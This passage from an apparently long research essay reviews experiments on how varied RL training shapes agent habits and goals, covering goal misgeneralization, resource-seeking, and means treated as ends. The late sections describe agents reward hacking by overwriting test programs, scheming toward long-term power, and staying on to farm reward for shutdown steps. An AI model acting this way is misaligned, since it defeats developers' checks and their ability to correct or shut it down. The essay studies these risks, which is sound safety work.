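But format can't explain every result. A model that knows only what an answer looks like can't apply a new rewriting rule, because the correct output depends on the rule. The string-rewriting models must have learned a general procedure for finding the first part of a rule in the text and replacing it with the second. Wei and colleagues also found that FLAN did much worse on held-out tasks if its training left out the instructions. That comparison is less decisive, because the test included instructions and the model had been trained without them.

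The Sokoban experiment comes closest to separating a habit from an ability. Early in training with fixed names, the models usually used new names when the instruction introduced them, but they stopped as training continued. Lin and colleagues then set up a version of the game in which the instruction introduced new names but the program accepted only the old ones. The Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time, almost as often as on the original puzzles, so it could still solve them but was ignoring the new names.

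When the names varied, the model had to read that part of the instruction every time, and it kept doing so. Training didn't reinforce this behavior with fixed names, because reading that part never improved an answer.

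## What more tasks and environments do in reinforcement learning

The Sokoban models kept reading the move names only when training varied those names. Evidence for the fourth premise, that varied training lets a habit carry over beyond the context where it was learned, requires a similar result for agents that act.

A behavior is more abstract the more it depends on the structure of a situation rather than on surface cues. Structure here means whatever determines whether the behavior will help, such as a missing fact that the agent could easily find out. Surface cues are details that happened to accompany this structure in training, such as a folder icon or the word "file".

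Suppose an agent has learned to check the free disk space before it downloads a large file. A test could use a text game about loading a truck, where one of several unfamiliar commands reports how much room is left. The tools, wording and setting are new, but in both tasks the next step uses up something that might run out, and checking takes only one step. A second version of the game would state in the instructions that the truck has plenty of room.

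| Kind of habit | Familiar setting, room unknown | New setting, room unknown | New setting, room stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to surface cues | Checks | Does not check | Does not check |
| Abstract | Checks | Checks | Does not check |
| Blanket | Checks | Checks | Checks |

Without the last column, an abstract habit looks the same as a blanket one. The difference matters for the argument about resources because an agent with an abstract habit would gather information or resources in unfamiliar places, but only where this helps with its task.

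Agents easily learn habits tied to surface cues. *Align While Search* (2025) describes language-model agents that learned to search rooms by imitating expert searches. When the researchers moved the objects but kept the room layout similar, the agents repeated a sequence of rooms from training in 84.5% of searches.

### Separating environments, tasks and attempts

Developers can expand training by adding environments, tasks or attempts at the same tasks. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its rules, which determine what actions are available, how they change the world, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting point and a test of success. Two environments with different code count as the same if the agent could not tell them apart by acting in them.

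They argue that an agent can master one set of rules with a fixed strategy, but that when the rules change, it has to work out the current ones by acting. If so, new environments should favor abstract habits more than new tasks do. Older experiments often varied less. Procgen, a 2020 collection of computer games, generated new levels so that researchers could test agents on ones they had not trained on, but each game's rules stayed the same.

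He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effects of environments, tasks and attempts separately. In their main experiment, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. They increased one kind of data at a time and fitted the results to

L = K D^(−α) + L∞

Here L is minus the logarithm of the success rate on test problems, D is the amount of the kind of data being increased, and K is a constant. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large D became. With a larger exponent α, the rest of the loss shrinks faster as D grows.

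| What increased | Range | Exponent α | Removable loss eliminated by doubling | Increase needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 8 to 256 | 0.41 | 25% | about 5 times |
| Tasks | 320 to 10,240 | 0.26 | 16% | about 14 times |
| Attempts at each task in each environment | 1 to 32 | 0.11 | 7% | more than 500 times |

The comparison between environments and tasks is well controlled, because every run in those two experiments had the same number of attempts and updates and nearly the same amount of computation. Increasing the number of environments from 8 to 256 therefore cut the agent's visits to each one from 32,000 to 1,000, yet success on the test problems improved. Extra attempts helped least, even though they used more computation. The exponents came in the same order in all 21 settings He and colleagues tried, which covered three model families, two training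 algorithms and five kinds of work. The researchers claim only that the order is general, because the values varied.

All the environments in the mathematics experiment were versions of one Python server. One version kept variables between calls and another cleared them. Others blocked a common library or cut off the output after 200 characters. An agent that had memorized a sequence of calls would fail on some of these versions, so it would do better to read the output and adjust. Varying only the random seeds, which changed the content but not the rules, gave an exponent of just 0.07.

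Adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments. This fits the earlier example of the agent that learned one fixed command on its only computer. But a shortage of environments probably limits the benefit of more tasks most when there are very few environments. When He and colleagues cut the environments from 256 to 64 and the attempts from eight to two, the exponent for tasks fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

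### New worlds and new structure

An environment can be new in two ways, which He and colleagues call a new world and a new structure. In a new world, the agent works on something different, such as another code repository, app or website. In a new structure, it has to work in a different way, such as with a different editing tool or a test program that reports errors in another format. The mathematics experiment had only one world, so its exponent of 0.41 measures only the effect of new structures.

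One experiment compared the effects of new worlds and new structure, keeping the number of environments at 64 and computation constant. It began with one world in 64 structural versions and moved step by step to eight worlds in eight versions each. Success at fixing bugs in unfamiliar repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%, and success on tasks with unfamiliar apps from 28.1% to 36.5%. The fitted exponent was 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structure, and the latter was about the same as the exponent for tasks. Outside mathematics, then, most of the advantage of environments over tasks came from new worlds.

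That estimate is based on only a few worlds, at most 11 repositories and eight apps. Success also rose on websites, from 24.0% to 31.3%, but this is weaker evidence. The test tasks used the same five sites as the training pool, so adding sites to training could have given the agent direct practice on the test sites.

*EnvFactory* (2026) also found that more environments helped in tool use. Its models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, all improved as the number of training environments grew from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The paper describes the returns as diminishing, but one would expect a smaller gain from the second step anyway, because it added only ten environments and the first added 25.

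### Diversity against quantity in tool use

More varied training can make up for having less of it. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated training tasks by first running real tools and then writing questions that the results could answer. Their 373 tools included web search, code execution and specialized tools for finance, biology, medicine and academic research.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on 12,000 examples spread over more and more of the four specialized fields. In the other, it was trained only on web research, and the number of examples was increased from 12,000 to 48,000. Training on more fields led to better results on unfamiliar tests, even with a quarter as many examples. But the tests included financial research and medical records, so adding fields also made the training more similar to the tests. In both experiments, the model learned by imitating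 successful examples rather than through reinforcement learning.

Another experiment suggests that adding new kinds of tools helps more than combining familiar tools in new ways. Chen and colleagues started with finance and increased the examples from 12,000 to 48,000 in two ways. Performance improved a little and then leveled off when they only made new combinations of the same finance tools. It kept improving for longer when they also brought in tools from new fields.

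They then added reinforcement learning, which raised the average score by 4.6 points for models trained on one field and 5.6 points for those trained on four. The models trained on more fields also had more training examples at both stages, so the larger gain could come from either variety or quantity. In *Forge* (2026), Li, Fang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on ten kinds of optimization puzzle and reported that task diversity improved generalization more than data quantity did. Those puzzles test written reasoning, not interaction with an environment.

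Narrow training can also make an agent worse at other tasks. A model built on Qwen3-8B and trained for web research scored 17.8% on the medical records test, compared with 38.4% for the original model. Chen and colleagues suggest that such agents rely too much on fixed routines, such as searching and then opening a page. A habit like this helps throughout web research but interferes with other kinds of work, so a habit can help on every training task without being abstract.

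### Robots, objects and scenes

The kind of diversity also mattered for simulated robots. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that picked up various objects about 30% of the time. They trained it further on 1 to 144 tasks, each pairing an object with a scene. Training on one task improved the policy on that task but made it worse with unfamiliar objects. With more tasks, the best method raised success by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects.

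When scenes and objects were varied separately, training on more scenes helped most with new scenes, and training on more objects helped most with new objects. Only the added objects raised the policy above its starting level on both new scenes and new objects. A new scene mainly changes what the robot sees, but a new object often requires a different grip, so varying what the robot has to do seems to have helped more than varying what it sees.

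Transfer also depended on how closely the training objects resembled the new ones. Success with knives and forks rose once training included spatulas, which need a similar grip, but stopped rising after 64 tasks. Korniak and colleagues suggest that the objects they added later were too different to help. Training seems to have added to a collection of known grips more than it taught a general rule for picking things up.

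Some of the improvement came from a method that left the robot's policy frozen and trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well each action would turn out. The policy proposed 32 actions, and the robot carried out the one the critic rated highest. With enough training tasks, this also improved success on unfamiliar objects. The policy's weights did not change, so its own tendencies could not have become more abstract, and the gain came from choosing better among the actions it already proposed.

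### When diversity slows later learning

Most experiments test an agent after its training has stopped, as earlier work did with the XLand collection of games. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead studies agents that keep training as the tasks change. In its grid world, Banyan, an agent must follow a recipe, combining or transforming objects in the right order to produce a goal object. The agent sees the map and a description of the goal, but not the recipe. The researchers could vary the maps, the objects in a recipe, or which of its steps depend on which.

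Agents trained on one set of tasks usually did worse on a new set, but the drop shrank toward zero as the first set became more varied in any of the three ways. In a second simulation, where the agent pushes objects by bumping into them, the drop shrank from about 95 percentage points to about 50 as the number of recipes rose from one to 1,000.

When agents had first trained on many recipe shapes, training on the second set of tasks did less harm to their performance on the first set, or even improved it. Training first on more maps or objects had no such visible effect. Seth and colleagues point out that an agent can reuse the same order of steps on a new map or with new objects, but has to learn a new order for each recipe shape.

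They then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row, and here too much variety became a problem. Each set combined n maps with n recipe shapes. With n = 16, success at the end of training on each set rose from about 69% on the first set to 94% on the tenth. With n = 256, it was already 79% on the third set but reached only 81% on the tenth. The n = 256 agents' success on the first set still rose from 77% to 93%, although they had not practiced it since the first phase.

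Seth and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which updates keep improving performance on what all the sets have in common but do less to fit each new set. Larger networks, a transformer, practice on old tasks and two other remedies did not remove the slowdown, which also appeared in a physics game. When one of those remedies gave each set its own output layer, success fell to about 10% at every switch and later training no longer improved performance on old sets, so that improvement seems to depend on sharing the output layer.

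These results support the idea that varied training strengthens what tasks have in common, even when it weakens what is specific to each one. For example, an agent trained on thousands of programs might start well in an unfamiliar one but be slow to learn its menus. But the sets in Banyan shared more than useful habits. The rules for combining objects never changed, so agents could have learned a large table of what each combination makes and used it on every new set.

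### What a success rate leaves open

An agent's success depends on how often it looks for the information it needs and on how well it does once it has looked. Suppose it looks around on half of its tasks, and succeeds 60% of the time when it looks and 20% when it doesn't. Its overall success rate is then

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

If broader training raises this to 56%, the agent might now look around on 90% of tasks. Or it might still look around on only half of them, but succeed 92% of the time when it does:

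0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 20% = 56%

The first agent has learned a stronger habit. The second might be better at reading the screen, know more about the tools, or make better use of what it finds. The scaling results and transfer tests are consistent with either case. They are good evidence that varied training makes agents more capable in new situations, which is part of the fourth premise, but they do not show which behaviors became more abstract.

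One way to separate these explanations would be to train copies of one model by reinforcement learning on different numbers of environments, with equal numbers of tasks and equal computation. The tests would use newly invented rules because, as *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out, many tests of learning agents use familiar settings whose rules a language model may already know from pretraining. Each copy would also receive a short manual for the new commands and have to show it could use them, to reduce the effect of differences in tool knowledge.

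The researchers would then record how often each copy checks for information when it is missing and when the instructions supply it. The abstract part of the habit is

rate of checking when information is missing − rate of checking when it is supplied

measured only in new settings. If this difference grows with the number of training environments, the habit has become more abstract. If both rates rise together, training has produced a blanket habit. And if neither rate changes but success improves when the information is supplied, then broader training has improved something else. The same test would work for resources if the researchers replaced the missing information with, for example, fuel that the agent may or may not need.

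### The nearest existing measurements

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) counts how often five language models scan or measure their surroundings at each point in a task. The stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then mostly moved, as we would expect if they had a general habit of looking around. But comparing finished models can't show whether varied training caused this pattern.

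*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tests agents' knowledge of an environment separately from their success in it. Gaps in their knowledge came more from too little exploration than from poor recall. The paper attributes the limited exploration to training that rewards finishing a task in few steps. If so, many current training tasks may do little to reinforce exploration beyond what the task needs.

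Dividing the work between two agents separates gathering information from using it more precisely. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of related tasks with a hidden pattern. In one example, the agent must guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always either 137 or 793. At first, the best strategy is to keep halving the range. An agent that notices the pattern can later guess the answer almost immediately.

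One agent plays the first few tasks, and another takes over with the full record of what happened. If only the first agent changes, any difference in the later scores comes from how well it gathered information, and if only the second changes, from how well it used that information.

Mittal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on whole series of tasks improved both abilities, and the gains carried over to environments held out of training. This is the most direct evidence here that reinforcement learning can teach agents a way of gathering information that works in new settings. But their main findings concern training on series of tasks and the feedback and instructions that agents receive, not the number of environments. Their method also scores information by how much it helps on later tasks, so the results don't show whether an agent would keep gathering information it had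 no use for.

The closest comparison of broader and narrower training used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents were likely to find them, such as in a file called "solution.sh", and recorded how often agents saw the solution and how often they then opened or used it. The researchers trained one copy of a model on a broad range of command-line tasks and another on AppWorld, a narrower set of everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars.

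| Test | Training | Success | Saw the solution | Used the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Broad | 34.5% | 90.8% | 6.3% |
| AppWorld | Narrow | 44.2% | 98.4% | 3.7% |
| Command-line tasks | Broad | 45.1% | 79.7% | 50.3% |
| Command-line tasks | Narrow | 44.6% | 65.6% | 40.8% |

On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy succeeded more often than the broadly trained one but made less use of the unexpected help. On the command-line tasks, the two copies succeeded about equally often, but the broadly trained one saw the solution more often, which suggests that it looked around more. Once they had seen the solution, the two copies used it in 63% and 62% of cases.

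The fourth premise predicts this result for looking around, but familiarity could also explain it. Each copy had trained on tasks like those in one of the two tests, and the broadly trained copy looked around more only on the test that resembled its training. An agent might also leave a file alone because using a ready-made solution seems like cheating. A stronger test would repeat the comparison with reinforcement learning, use settings unfamiliar to both copies, and hide ordinary clues instead of complete answers.

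## Whether training on many tasks teaches abilities or goals

The fifth premise is that inclinations, not only abilities, carry over to new settings. Training on many tasks is a reason to doubt this, because a fixed inclination toward any one thing tends to hurt performance when the task changes.

### Why preferences for particular objects cancel

Suppose an agent trains in a building that contains ten objects, such as a mug and a lamp. In each of its ten tasks, an instruction names one object, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it goes to that object first. Finding a way around walls helps on all ten tasks, so training on each one pushes the weights behind navigation in the same direction.

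Preferences between objects work differently. Suppose the agent goes to object j with a probability proportional to

exp(b_j + c) if the instruction names object j, and exp(b_j) if it does not

Here b_j is the agent's preference for object j, which is the same on every task, and c is the strength of its response to the instruction. All start at zero, so the agent chooses each object 10% of the time. Raising the preference for the mug increases success on the mug task at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. On each of the other nine tasks, it lowers success at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total is 0.09 − 9 × 0.01 = 0. Raising c increases success at a rate of 0.09 on every task, or 0.9 in total.

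Once c is above zero, any standing preference for one object lowers average success. Suppose c has grown until the agent picks the right object 90% of the time. If the agent also preferred the mug as strongly as it responds to the instruction, it would succeed almost always on the mug task but only 48% of the time on the others, for an average of 53%. Gradient descent would then push the preference back toward zero. By this argument, training on many tasks teaches only abilities. The agent keeps a general skill at reaching things and a habit of reading the instruction to find out which thing to reach.

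The argument holds only if the agent can tell the tasks apart. Without an instruction, average success is 10% whichever object the agent prefers, so training neither creates a preference for the mug nor removes one left over from earlier training. If the mug were the right object slightly more often than the others, training without instructions would teach the agent to go to the mug every time.

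### Policies that take the goal as an input

Researchers often build this separation into an agent. An ordinary value function estimates how much reward an agent will collect from its current situation. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value functions, which also take the goal as an input. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), each training episode begins with a randomly drawn starting point and goal, the network sees the goal at every step, and the goal determines the reward function.

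One common design, which *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains, has three parts:

Q(s, a, g) = h(x(s, a), y(g))

Here Q is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s when the goal is g. One part of the network, x, encodes the situation and action. Another part, y, encodes the goal, and h combines the two encodings. Training on any goal updates x, so what the agent learns about doors and walls while looking for the mug also helps it find the lamp.

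Successor features separate effects from goals more explicitly. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) writes the reward for a step as φ · w, where φ lists what happened in that step and w lists how much the task rewards each kind of event. For a given policy, the successor features ψ are the expected totals of φ from now on, usually with a discount for later steps. The policy's value on any task is ψ · w. The agent can reuse ψ when the task changes, because only w changes. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes the entries of w as preferences for the features in φ.

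Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, loses 0.01 for each step, and uses up one key per chest. It enters a maze with ten keys and three chests, and it can follow either of two policies. Without discounting, the policies have the following values.

| Policy | Keys | Chests | Steps | Value | Value with a bonus of 0.1 per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect every key, then open chests | 10 | 3 | 60 | 2.40 | 3.40 |
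| Collect only the keys it needs | 3 | 3 | 25 | 2.75 | 3.05 |

An agent with the correct w gives no weight to keys themselves. It collects three to open chests and leaves the rest. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines such estimates with a rule for choosing the best action across all known policies, and proves that an agent should do well on a new task if it has seen a similar one.

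The last column shows how a small standing preference for keys would reverse the choice. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, both policies would collect all three keys, so the preference would change nothing. An agent trained only in such mazes would earn the same reward with or without it.

### Why a useful means might not cancel

Unlike the mug, keys can help on nearly every task. The negative updates that removed the preference for the mug are therefore mostly absent, so a standing preference for keys can survive. A goal of acquiring resources could survive for the same reason, as could the other two kinds of goal on Ngo's list, following instructions and satisfying whoever checks the work.

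Suppose collecting keys adds 0.5 to the reward on nine tasks out of ten and costs 0.1 on the tenth. If the agent collects keys with probability q, the average gradient toward collecting them is

q(1 − q)(0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.44 q(1 − q)

At q = ½, this is 0.11. Suppose the agent can also recognize the tenth task and has a separate weight that suppresses collecting there. That weight's gradient is only 0.0025, 44 times smaller than the gradient for the general habit. Once the agent collects keys 99% of the time on every task, the gradient for the exception falls to about 0.0001, because the agent rarely leaves the keys alone and so rarely learns that doing so would be better on the tenth task.

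More training would still favor the exception, so whether the standing preference lasts depends on what the tasks contain.

| Training tasks | Effect on a standing preference for the means |
|---|---|
| The means always helps | Training strengthens the preference |
| It is sometimes useless but costs nothing | Training does not push against the preference in those cases |
| It is sometimes costly, and the policy can't tell when | The preference survives if the average gain exceeds the average cost |
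| It is sometimes costly, and the policy can tell when | Training favors using the means only when it helps, but slowly if the costly cases are rare |

A good test of the fifth premise therefore needs a means that has become useless or costly, and an agent that can see this.

### Keys, coins and cheese

The experiment with keys and chests that Ngo and colleagues cite comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had the reverse. In the test mazes, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

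Langosco and colleagues don't report how often the agent collected too many keys. They suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because keys gave it more frequent feedback than chests did. The result shows that an agent can pursue a means that has no further use, even when it can observe the relevant facts. But this agent had a single objective, no written instruction, and no experience of spare keys. It fits the first row of the table, where even the abilities-only argument implies no correction.

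Another of their agents played CoinRun, a game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent trained on very varied obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. As with the Sokoban models, the result depended on whether training varied the relevant feature.

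It is also unclear whether the CoinRun agent had a goal in Ngo and colleagues' stricter sense, which requires choosing behavior by predicting its outcome. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent's critic estimated that future reward was highest just before the wall, yet the policy went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it. "Go right" meets the looser definition of a goal, but the agent may have been following a heuristic.

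Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested the last row of the table. A simulated mouse could see its whole maze. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, but some had ten keys and three chests, where collecting every key wasted time. The researchers varied the share of mazes with spare keys from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. With ordinary training, the mouse kept giving keys too much priority until that share reached about 10%. In another task, 1% was enough for the mouse to learn to pursue cheese instead of the dish that usually held it.

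Their theory explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. If the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, pursuing the wrong thing in 1% of mazes lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could stop at a policy that does this. Training much longer made the mouse only slightly more reliable in the task with the dish.

The researchers propose training on the mazes with the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the policy gets. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward on any mixture of those mazes is within ε of the best possible. In practice, the method worked well when a program calculated the best possible reward for each maze. When the estimate came from the mouse's own attempts, one version did worse in the keys and chests mazes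 than ordinary training. The mouse rarely did well in mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated its regret there.

These results are stronger evidence against the ten-task computer agent learning a standing preference for resources than against it learning a standing habit of looking around. Searching for resources would waste steps on far more than 10% of its tasks, and the agent could usually tell which ones from the instruction and the screen. Looking around unnecessarily takes few steps, so training would discourage it only weakly. A set of long projects that nearly all require money or computing power would be more like the mazes where keys are always scarce.

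### What maze agents came to prefer

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied preferences on a larger scale. They trained 298 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Each agent learned to pursue one object, such as a red cross, or one object and then another. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colors or shapes that had never been goals, for 100 episodes per pair.

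To test whether these choices were coherent, they gave each object a score for each agent. The probability of choosing object A over object B is then

1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

An agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in each of the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.7% of the held-out pairs. Training had not required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, so this is good evidence that training on particular goals produces preferences that carry over to new objects. However, the ranking need not involve planning, because an agent that simply moved toward whatever looked most like its training object would also make consistent choices.

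An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Without distractors, the second stage contained nothing blue or diamond-shaped. The old preferences therefore did not reduce the agent's reward, so it is less surprising that they lasted.

When a feature was repeated across tasks, agents valued it more, and this made them value new features less. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. In general, agents trained on more features pursued more kinds of object.

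Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, from which it calculates how much the agent values each color and shape. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and the agent is more likely to go to an object with a higher value. The model performs gradient ascent on the ten numbers, as if they were the policy, until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. In the full model, some features learn faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another.

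In a simpler version, the target is 1, all features learn equally fast, and all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond ½ each. A red cross is then worth ½, so training on it adds another ½, split equally between red and cross. Red rises to ¾, cross reaches ¼, and diamond stays at ½. Training on the red cross alone would have given red and cross ½ each, so the earlier training halved the cross's gain.

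The full model fits 57 settings shared by all 298 agents. Its average error, a measure of the gap between predicted and observed choice probabilities, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last goal had an error of 0.204, so earlier training mattered. But a version that left out the order of training reached 0.153, nearly as good as the full model. The model also predicted the choices of agents with two goals fairly well after being fitted only to agents with one.

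The same rule supports the claim that a common means can become a preference. Suppose training rotates among ten goals that are all red but have different shapes. In the simple version, red ends up with a value of 10/11, or about 0.91, and each shape with about 0.09. The agent would then go to almost any red object. But if some of the goals were blue and had red distractors beside them, the gradient on those tasks would lower the value of red, as the cancellation argument predicts.

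Brown and Young's experiments don't settle which effect would be stronger in broad training. Their agents learned one or two goals in sequence, rather than many at once, and received no instruction specifying which object to pursue. Brown and Young also used one kind of network and trained each agent only once. Shape influenced these agents more than color did, while an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which features become preferences may depend heavily on such details of the setup.

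### One planner with many uses

The post *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* takes the cancellation argument much further. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose plans and heuristics all serve one fixed goal. The post argues that in sufficiently varied training, any substitute for the training objective will fail somewhere. Any additional goal would sometimes distract the agent, so training would remove it at a rate that depends on how distracting it is. The result would be an agent that pursues the training objective at the expense of everything else and gathers resources only as a means to that objective.

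A commenter objects that an agent with some other goal could score just as well if it understood the training and went along with it. The commenter also finds the argument nearly circular, because "sufficiently varied" seems to mean varied enough to produce the predicted result. The post's rule also implies that training is slow to remove a distraction that lowers the score only a little, so a mild preference could last a long time.

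The two writers agree that an agent facing unfamiliar situations needs a planner that works out new heuristics as it goes. They disagree about what the agent would use it for. The post's author argues that gradient descent improves the planner only when the agent uses it to earn reward, so training also strengthens the habit of using it for that purpose. An agent trained to win races might have a planner that could solve almost any problem, but would use it only to win races.

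The commenter replies that an agent in varied training would use its planner for many different things in a single episode, such as mapping the area or finding a way across a river. The commenter doubts that the planner would become general if training were too narrow for that. The commenter's example is human planning, which evolution shaped through its effect on reproduction. People use it for whatever they want, and evolution influences those wants mostly through older attractions, such as the appeal of food. The author accepts that the agent would have many subgoals, provided it chose them because they helped it win.

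The example with ten objects suggests that the commenter and the author are each right about a different part of the agent. The planner receives a different subgoal each time, so a bias toward one would make it worse at the others. Training should therefore make the planner general, as the commenter expects. But training also reinforces whichever requests to the planner tend to lead to reward, as the author says. If "get more money" were a useful request on most tasks, the agent might come to make it out of habit and then pursue money with all of its planning ability, even though the planner itself would favor no goal. No experiment in the discussion tests this possibility.

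### How much a slight preference could matter

Even a weak preference for a means can have large effects if an agent optimizes for it strongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with an agent that moves among three states. The ordinary state has a reward of 0. The means has a reward of −1 but gives access to the end, which has a large reward. From the end, the agent returns to the ordinary state and usually has to wait a long time before it can reach the means again. The agent can also stay at the means indefinitely.

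Suppose the reward for the end is 100 and the wait averages 1,000 steps. A full cycle then takes about 1,002 steps and earns 99, or about 0.1 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Now suppose the agent is trained on a slightly wrong reward function, which gives 1 at the means instead of −1. Staying there earns 1 per step, while a full cycle still earns only about 0.1. The best policy for the wrong reward function is therefore to stay at the means forever, which earns −1 per step under the correct one, the worst any policy can do. Any reward above about 0.1 at the means, a thousandth of the reward for the end, would have the same effect.

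Marklund and colleagues define the error more generally as

wrong reward = (1 − β) × correct reward + β × value

where a state's value includes the reward it is likely to lead to later, and β measures how far the two have been mixed up. They prove that, however small β is, the best policy for the wrong reward is the worst possible one if the end is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. The error can arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices, since people often choose things for what they lead to.

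They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't return often to states with high reward, but it can return often to useful states that have little reward of their own. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there, because the function gave it credit for being close to success. Similarly, if people reward an agent for steps toward shutting down, it may get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

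Resources could meet both conditions, because a project ends only once, while an agent can earn money for as long as it keeps running. But the proofs concern an error in the reward function and a policy that is optimal for that faulty function over unlimited time. A preference that a network picks up while training on the correct reward is different, because any attempt in which it keeps the agent from finishing gets a lower score. The result would apply to such a preference mainly after training, if the agent planned well over much longer periods than it had practiced and weighed the means against the end as the faulty reward function does. An agent that only had a habit of picking up keys on its way to the chests would waste some time but still open the chests.

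## Pleasing the grader as the behavior every task rewards

All ten of the ten-task agent's tasks have a grader, but few have resources worth gathering. If gradient descent favors behaviors that earn reward on every task, it should favor pleasing the grader over gathering resources. Following instructions also earns reward on all ten tasks. An agent that follows instructions and one that aims to please the grader will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards exactly what the instructions specify.

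A flawed grader can reward an agent for something other than following instructions. Suppose the grader for the bug-finding task checks only whether a test program reports success. The agent can fix the bug, or it can overwrite the test program to always report success. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Suppose also that honest work passes half the time and that two of the ten graders can always be fooled. An agent that follows instructions then passes 50% of tasks, while one that does whatever the grader rewards passes 60%. Training favors the second agent, but its advantage comes only from the two tasks with flawed graders.

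### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a general account of which motivations training should produce. It treats a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect its behavior. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behavior that training rewards, because the update then strengthens both. A motivation is a pattern that favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to a certain outcome.

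Three kinds of motivation could earn the highest possible reward.

| Kind | What it aims at | Why it scores well in training | What it might do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or something else closely tied to keeping its influence | It aims at what training selects for | Continue to do what seems to be rewarded |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that later influence would serve | A high score preserves its influence | Try to gain long-term power |
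| Mixture of drives (a "kludge") | Several narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model | The drives together add up to high reward | Depends on the drives |

Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a drive to gather resources during coding tasks would not earn the highest reward unless other motivations put the resources to use. A standing preference for resources could therefore survive training as one part of a mixture of motivations, but training would favor it less than a motivation that earns the highest reward on its own.

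The argument for general motivations resembles the argument about shared subroutines. An agent in a new environment may have no narrow drive that fits, but it may still be able to work out what the grader will reward. A general motivation to get reward then leads it to the right action, and the update strengthens that motivation, whereas narrow drives gain influence only in the environments they suit.

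This argument depends on how varied the graders are, and many different tasks can share one kind of grader. If a thousand programming tasks are all graded by test programs, training on them strengthens "make the tests pass" as much as it strengthens "get a high reward". Mallen and Shlegeris accept that if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow drive for each could be enough.

In the model, selection is like Bayesian reasoning, with reward as the evidence and everything else that affects what a network learns as the prior. A bias toward simplicity may favor fitness-seekers and schemers, since one motivation covers every context. A bias toward speed may favor mixtures of narrow heuristics, which need less reasoning. The number of possible schemers also favors them, because almost any long-term goal could lead to scheming. The motivations that developers intend may also be more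 likely from the start if the training text describes them clearly.

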